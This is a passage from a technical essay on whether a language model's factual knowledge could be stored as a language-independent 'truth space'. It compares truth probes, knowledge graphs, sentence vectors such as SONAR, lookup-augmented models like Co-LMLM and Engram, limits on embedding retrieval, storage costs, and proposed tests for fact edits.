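- *Coherence:* rewordings get the same verdict, and the verdicts on "A", "not A" and "A and B" fit together.
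- *Uniformity:* one method of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use:* the model relies on it when it produces an answer.

No single standard is enough to identify a truth space. Azaria and Mitchell trained an accurate probe on statements without negations, but its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein tested it on negated common facts. Coherence can be tested even when nobody knows the truth. For example, the probabilities that the number of stars is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. But a probe that tracks what is "true according to most Westerners" could be about as coherent as one that tracks truth. To test whether a model uses a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest pushing its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper into the rain,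 it was using that belief.

By these standards, the truth directions in capable models are weakest on use, because most of the interventions changed how a model labelled a statement and few tested whether the model then gave different advice. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief must be over time, which matters for models whose representation of a claim can change during a conversation.

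For Chalmers, finding the concepts in a model isn't enough, because a belief is an attitude to a proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and it may hold either as a goal, a belief or a supposition. He discusses a 2024 study that split the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet into 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, but a list of active concepts doesn't show what the model takes to be true of the bridge.

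He therefore proposes *thought logging*, a system that would list a model's goals, judgments and degrees of confidence as they change. A log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning and 80% confidence that moving the queen will achieve it. A log of active judgments would include persistent beliefs, such as the facts in a truth space, only when they became active.

The two accounts disagree about how beliefs must be stored. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal mark for truth that one method can read, partly because such a mark would be useful to researchers. Chalmers thinks that a system can have beliefs even if nothing in its design corresponds to belief. If he is right, a model could believe that Paris is the capital of France without having a separate part for that belief to copy out. An interpreter could still write the belief down, but in Lewis's format the entry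 would be a sentence, so the store would again contain language. Chalmers allows for new notation where no sentence expresses what the system believes.

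## What a proposal to store such a space would have to show

Someone who could read every belief in a model would still have to choose a format for saving them. "Storing the geometry" could mean saving any of these things:

| What to store | Entry for France's capital | What it takes to read the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 4,096 numbers that a model computed for "The capital of France is" | a probe, or the later layers of that model |
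| The function that computes them | no separate entry, because the fact is in the weights | the whole model |
| Sentence vectors | about 1,000 numbers for "Paris is the capital of France" | a decoder trained on such vectors |
| Symbolic facts | (France, capital, Paris) | a lookup program, and something that puts the result into words |

At 2 bytes per number, a table of two million hidden states, each with 4,096 numbers, takes about 16 gigabytes. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take about the same space and can compute those states and any others. But saving the weights means keeping the model, with language and knowledge still mixed together. The closest existing attempts therefore use symbolic facts, sentence vectors, or a mixture of vectors and text.

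### Knowledge graphs and graphs of vectors

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. Wikidata, for example, uses the codes Q142 for France, P36 for "capital" and Q90 for Paris, and attaches names in many languages to each code. A simple program can turn (Q142, P36, Q90) into an English or French sentence, so a store of facts that can be put into any language already exists. It isn't a geometry, though, and people must define every relation in advance.

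Knowledge graph embeddings add a geometry to a knowledge graph by training a vector for each entity and relation, so that triples in the graph score higher than other triples. Their main use is to suggest missing facts, since a high score for a triple outside the graph is a hint that it may be true. For facts already in the graph, the vectors only approximate what the graph stores exactly.

In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) proposed quasilinguistic neural representations, which combine graphs and vectors. Vectors replace the words of a sentence, and a graph replaces its syntax. For "Alice loves Bob", the graph would record who loves whom, and the vector for Alice could contain much more than her name. In *QNRs*, his longer report on the idea, Drexler imagines large collections of these structures that machines could search by association and add to, as people add to a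 literature. The structures still resemble sentences, as "quasilinguistic" suggests, and the independent summary *QNR Prospects* describes the method as combining natural-language words with neural representations of their meanings.

Drexler's later essay, *LLMs and Beyond*, describes a similar store called a Large Knowledge Model. A language model would retrieve bundles of vectors, each linked to its sources, instead of passages of text. People could add bundles, correct them, and save the results of earlier reasoning. But he concedes in a footnote that vector databases are poorly suited to large sets of named entities and relations, and he suggests using a graph database for those. "Paris is the capital of France" would therefore probably be stored in a graph. Both designs are proposals with no test results.

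### Sentence vectors

Meta has built a model that processes whole sentences as vectors and puts them into a particular language only at the end. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, use "concept" for what one of these vectors represents, which is roughly the content of a sentence. *The Future of AI* (2025) describes three parts:

1. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector.
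2. The core receives the vectors so far and produces new ones.
3. A decoder turns the new vectors into text or speech.

The encoder accepts more than 200 languages as text and 76 as speech. The decoder can express the same vector in different languages, and Barrault and colleagues claim that the model generalizes to many languages without being trained on them.

The vectors come from *SONAR* (2023). According to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024), SONAR's text encoder computes 1,024 numbers for each token and averages them over the sentence. During training, a decoder has to recover the sentence or its translation from this average. There is also a penalty on the squared distance between the vectors e of two translations:

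|e(Paris is the capital of France) − e(Paris est la capitale de la France)|²

The penalty would be smallest if every sentence had the same vector. The decoder's task prevents this, because the decoder could not recover a sentence from a vector that all sentences share. This task is also the only part of the training that pushes the vector for "Paris is the capital of France" away from the vector for its negation.

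SONAR shows that engineers can train a space in which wording matters much less than content. But a penalty in its training forces translations together, so the result doesn't show that ordinary language models arrange their knowledge this way.

The Large Concept Model isn't a truth space either, because the facts are in the weights of its core, and its sentence vectors carry content into and out of that core. Saving the SONAR vectors of a million true sentences would store those sentences in a compact code, with the same fact in many places.

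One successor, *SONAR-LLM* (2025), also predicts sentence vectors, but it is trained to maximize the probability of the right words after decoding. Its experiments are only in English, and the paper claims no fundamentally new abilities beyond those of existing language models. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) is a newer set of sentence vectors for text and speech in very many languages.

### Models that look facts up

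Another approach is to keep an ordinary language model and move the facts out of its weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, extracted 54.6 million triples from Wikipedia and inserted lookups into the training text. For example, just before Napoleon's birth date, the text contains a lookup with his name and the relation "birth date", followed by the answer. The model is trained to write the lookup but not to predict the answer, so training does little to make it memorize the answer. When the trained model writes a lookup, a program finds the closest match in the database of triples and inserts the value.

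This model, with 382 million parameters, scored 31.9 on the accuracy of its biographies, compared with 14.0 for a model of the same design without lookups. LLaMA2-7B, which has about 18 times as many parameters, scored 34.0.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written lookups with hidden states. To look up a fact, the model produces a special marker, and a program compares the hidden state at that marker with 240 million stored keys. Each key is the state that the model computed just before a fact in Wikipedia, and is stored with the text of that fact. The program inserts the text stored with the best-matching key, and the model continues writing. To make this matching work, training raises the dot product between each key and the state for a question that its fact answers, relative to the dot products of mismatched pairs.

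The next table shows results for models with 360 million parameters. PopQA has questions about rare entities, SimpleQA has deliberately difficult questions, and T-REx has factual statements for the model to complete.

| | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model with text retrieval | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Model with the vector-keyed store | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
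| Same model with the store switched off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |

The model does worse than the ordinary one on every test when the store is switched off, so training kept many facts out of its weights. With the store on, its SimpleQA score is close to GPT-4o mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But SimpleQA is meant to measure what models know from their weights, so a small model that can search 240 million entries has a large advantage.

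The hidden states work well as an index. In another version, the model instead wrote an English question for each lookup, and its scores fell to 15.4 on TriviaQA and 7.5 on SimpleQA. Part of the drop may come from the separate small model that turned those questions into vectors.

The index still depends on wording. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, the model retrieved a cinematographer and then text about a photographic magazine. It got 45 of 100 sampled PopQA questions wrong. It retrieved the wrong text in 32 of these, failed to look up the right thing in 12, and misused a correct result in only one. Some questions were ambiguous, such as "Who is the author of Rage?", since at least five books have that title.

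This system uses geometry to find facts but stores them as text. Feldman and colleagues chose text so that people can read, trace and edit the entries. They object that people can't directly inspect or edit the memory in earlier systems that store it as learned vectors, such as memory layers.

DeepSeek's Engram stores vectors but looks them up by wording (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). At each position, a formula converts the last few tokens, such as "New York", into row numbers in a large table. The model combines the vectors from those rows, scales the result by a number between 0 and 1 according to how well it fits the current hidden state, and adds it to that state. Because the row numbers depend only on the tokens, a computer can fetch the vectors in advance. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory slowed the model by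 less than 3%.

A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, and 5.0 points higher on the reasoning test BBH, than a model without it that had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. Cheng and colleagues think Engram's table spares the early layers from piecing together familiar names and phrases. In smaller models, the best results came when the table replaced 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. Giving the table much more than that made the models worse.

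Engram ignores differences such as capital letters, but "the capital of France" and "la capitale de la France" lead to different rows in its memory table. So its success is evidence that memory can be separated from computation, but not from language.

### What a vector must offer for its size

Suppose a store covers 10 million entities and 1,000 relations. Identifying a triple takes

log₂ 10,000,000 + log₂ 1,000 + log₂ 10,000,000 ≈ 23.3 + 10.0 + 23.3 ≈ 57 bits

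A hidden state with 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, or about 1,150 times as much.

| Entry | Bits | Triples that fit in the same space |
|---|---|---|
| Triple | 57 | 1 |
| Compressed key in the store of Feldman and colleagues | 1,920 | 34 |
| SONAR sentence vector | 16,384 | 287 |
| Hidden state with 4,096 numbers | 65,536 | 1,150 |

Storing a billion facts takes about 7 gigabytes as triples and about 8 terabytes as hidden states. The figure for triples is slightly too low, since they also need a list of names and definitions of the relations. A vector can also hold more than one fact. If a single vector for France gave exact answers to 1,150 different questions, it would take no more space than the triples for those answers.

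A vector that only maps "capital of France" to "Paris" therefore takes far more storage than the fact needs. To justify its size, it has to do something a triple can't, such as represent a claim that fits none of the 1,000 relations, capture degrees of similarity, match a question nobody anticipated, or support conclusions nobody entered.

There is some evidence that a richer format helps. Feldman and colleagues also trained a 360-million-parameter model with a store of triples. When both models learned only from Wikipedia, it scored 15.6 on TriviaQA, while the model with vector keys and free text scored 31.4. On T-REx, both scored 47.4. The vector-keyed store had 240 million entries and the triple store had about 145 million, so some of the gain on TriviaQA may come from covering more facts.

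### Which sets of answers vectors can retrieve

Some questions have several answers. Suppose a store represents questions and entries as vectors of length 1, and returns the k entries whose vectors have the highest dot products with the question's vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions limits which sets of entries the store can return.

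They require a safety margin. For each set, there must be a question that gives every entry in the set a score at least 2γ higher than any entry outside it. If that holds for every set of k entries out of n, and C(n, k) is the number of such sets, then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

The proof packs balls into a larger ball:

1. Take two different sets S and T, an entry i that is only in S, and an entry j that is only in T. The question for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the question for T scores j at least 2γ above i.
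2. Adding the two inequalities gives (u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ. The difference v_i − v_j has length at most 2, so u_S and u_T are at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around all the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. In d dimensions, the large ball has ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ times the volume of a small one, so there can't be more questions than that.

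Weller and colleagues use γ = 0.1, which they consider roughly typical in practice. For ten million entries, the minimum number of dimensions is:

| Size of each set | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions needed, at least | 14 | 61 | 521 | 4,257 |

A store with 4,096 dimensions therefore can't return every set of 1,000 entries with that margin.

But nobody will ask for most of those sets. Ten million subjects and 1,000 relations make 10¹⁰ simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?". For that many questions, the same argument rules out only stores with fewer than 10 dimensions. The limit matters more when people combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", as in "French novels from the 1840s that aren't by George Sand", because the number of possible sets then grows very quickly.

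The margin is also essential. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) shows that, without one, knowledge graph embeddings can rank all the facts correctly in 2c + 1 dimensions, where c is the largest number of right answers to any question. For capitals, c is 1, so three numbers are enough. To see why, number the capitals from 1 to 200 and give capital number t the vector (1, t, t²). If Paris is number 57, let the question about France have the vector (−3,248.75, 114, −1). The dot product is

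−3,248.75 + 114t − t² = ¼ − (t − 57)²

which is ¼ for Paris and negative for every other capital. But after rescaling all the vectors to length 1, Paris leads its nearest rival by less than one ten-millionth, and rounding the numbers to 2 bytes would destroy that lead. The paper also questions whether ordinary training could find such a solution.

Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without any text, to test what training can find. With 45 dimensions, this worked for every pair among up to about 626 entries. Their figure of 250 million entries for 4,096 dimensions is an extrapolation far beyond 45 dimensions.

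Real embedding models do much worse than either limit. Weller and colleagues wrote 46 short texts about what different people like and asked 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two right answers. The best embedding model ranked only 54.3% of the right answers in its top two, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly with all the texts in its prompt. A lack of dimensions is not the embedding models' main problem here, because twelve are enough to represent this task and the best model had 4,096. A store could avoid both problems by using vectors to find Jon's entry and an ordinary list for what he likes.

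### Seven tests

A proposed truth space should pass tests that a simpler store would fail, or at least match the simpler store while using fewer resources. The tests should use invented facts, because the language module might already encode real ones.

| Test | Design | Baseline | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wordings and languages | Store facts in English, then ask about them in wordings and languages that played no part in building the store | Keyword search with machine-translated questions | Accuracy is no better than the baseline's, or falls sharply outside the original wordings |
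| New language module | Replace the module and train the new one on half of the facts | The same module with the facts shuffled among the entries | On the other half, the real store does no better than the shuffled one |
| Round trip | Turn a sentence into an entry, express it in another language, and turn it back | Ordinary machine translation | More reversed roles or lost negations than in the baseline |
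| One edit | Change one fact, then ask about it in many wordings and ask about related facts | A knowledge graph with rules | Some wordings or implied facts keep the old answer, or unrelated facts change |
| Unstated facts | Leave out facts that follow from stored ones and ask for them | A knowledge graph with rules, and the language module with an empty store | Accuracy is below the graph's, or no higher than with the empty store |
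| A changing world | Apply thousands of dated corrections one after another | A database with dates | Corrections require retraining, or other answers get worse as corrections accumulate |
| Equal storage | Give each system the same number of bytes and a language module of the same size | Text retrieval and a knowledge graph | The store beats neither baseline overall and has no type of question on which it beats both |

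Keyword search is a strong baseline only when the question and the entry share words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the things people like with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the keyword method's score fell by more than 89%, while the score of one embedding model, Qwen3, fell by 38.9%. Vectors help with rewording, but a 38.9% drop would still be a serious problem for a store meant to be independent of wording.

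Replacing the language module is easy if the knowledge is stored as triples or text, since any model can learn to read them, but harder if it is stored as hidden states. Feldman and colleagues take their keys from one particular model, and they acknowledge that adapting the index after fine-tuning that model is an open problem. Switching to a different model would require processing all of Wikipedia again or translating between the two models' spaces, as in vec2vec.

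The usual measures of translation quality could miss the most important errors in the round trip. For example, a score based on shared words would barely fall if a sentence lost its "not". The test should instead count lost negations and how often "Alice loves Bob" comes back as "Bob loves Alice". Sentences with unlikely content are especially useful test cases, because a decoder that has learned what people usually write might replace that content with something more common.

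### Edits and their consequences

Suppose a store lists Almaty as the capital of Kazakhstan, which was true until 1997, and someone changes the entry to Astana. A good store should then give these answers:

| Question | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| What is Kazakhstan's capital city? | Astana |
| Quelle est la capitale du Kazakhstan ? | Astana |
| What is the capital of the country where the Baikonur launch site is? | Astana |
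| Is Almaty the capital of Kazakhstan? | no |
| What was the capital of Kazakhstan in 1995? | Almaty |
| What is the largest city in Kazakhstan? | Almaty |

Researchers call the changes in implied facts the ripple effects of an edit. Benchmarks for ripple effects include follow-up questions like the one about Baikonur, because an edited model may reproduce the new fact but still give answers based on the old one.

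With a knowledge graph, a program answers that question by looking up Baikonur's country and then that country's capital, so it returns the new value. A table of hidden states has a separate state for each wording of the question, so someone would have to find and change them all. The store of Feldman and colleagues has a similar problem because it contains an entry for every marked mention of a fact. Many Wikipedia pages mention Kazakhstan's capital, and correcting one entry wouldn't correct the others.

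Deleting facts has worked well in tests. Feldman and colleagues added facts about 200 invented authors to their store, then removed the entries for 5% of them. On questions about those authors, the model became statistically indistinguishable from one that had never learned about them, and its other abilities didn't suffer. But these authors appear only in the biographies written for the test, so it was easy to find every relevant entry. The test also didn't cover facts that follow from the deleted ones.

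A geometry might be better at inference than a plain list of facts, such as a graph. If the store records who Ana's mother is and who that woman's mother is, a graph needs a rule to find Ana's grandmother. In the path-star experiments, trained vectors linked things several steps apart without a rule. A fair test would compare the geometry with the graph on relations that nobody wrote rules for, and check that the geometry doesn't also produce many falsehoods.

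Names can also change while the facts stay the same. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back to Astana in 2022. Each change means one new label in a store with one entry per city, but it affects every sentence that names the city in a store built from sentences. Either store needs dates for names too, because an old newspaper article that mentions Nur-Sultan isn't wrong.

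### A fair comparison of storage

In the table of results, the vector-keyed store did better than text retrieval on PopQA and SimpleQA but worse on TriviaQA and T-REx. Using both gave 48.8 on TriviaQA, 51.8 on PopQA, 27.8 on SimpleQA and 86.5 on T-REx, so each seems to find facts that the other misses.

The systems did not have equal storage, however. A compressed key takes about 240 bytes, so 240 million keys take about 58 gigabytes. That is 80 times the size of the 360-million-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter. The Wikipedia text used for training has about 3 billion tokens, or roughly 12 gigabytes at four characters per token, so the keys alone are almost five times as large as the text they index.

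A fair comparison would count the space taken by the facts, keys, names and language module in every system, and would let the baselines use all of the available space. With 58 gigabytes, text retrieval could add several times as much text as Wikipedia contains, or use a better search method than the keyword search in this comparison. A knowledge graph could hold about 8 billion triples, but its builders would first have to find that many facts worth storing, so its limit may be the supply of facts rather than the space.
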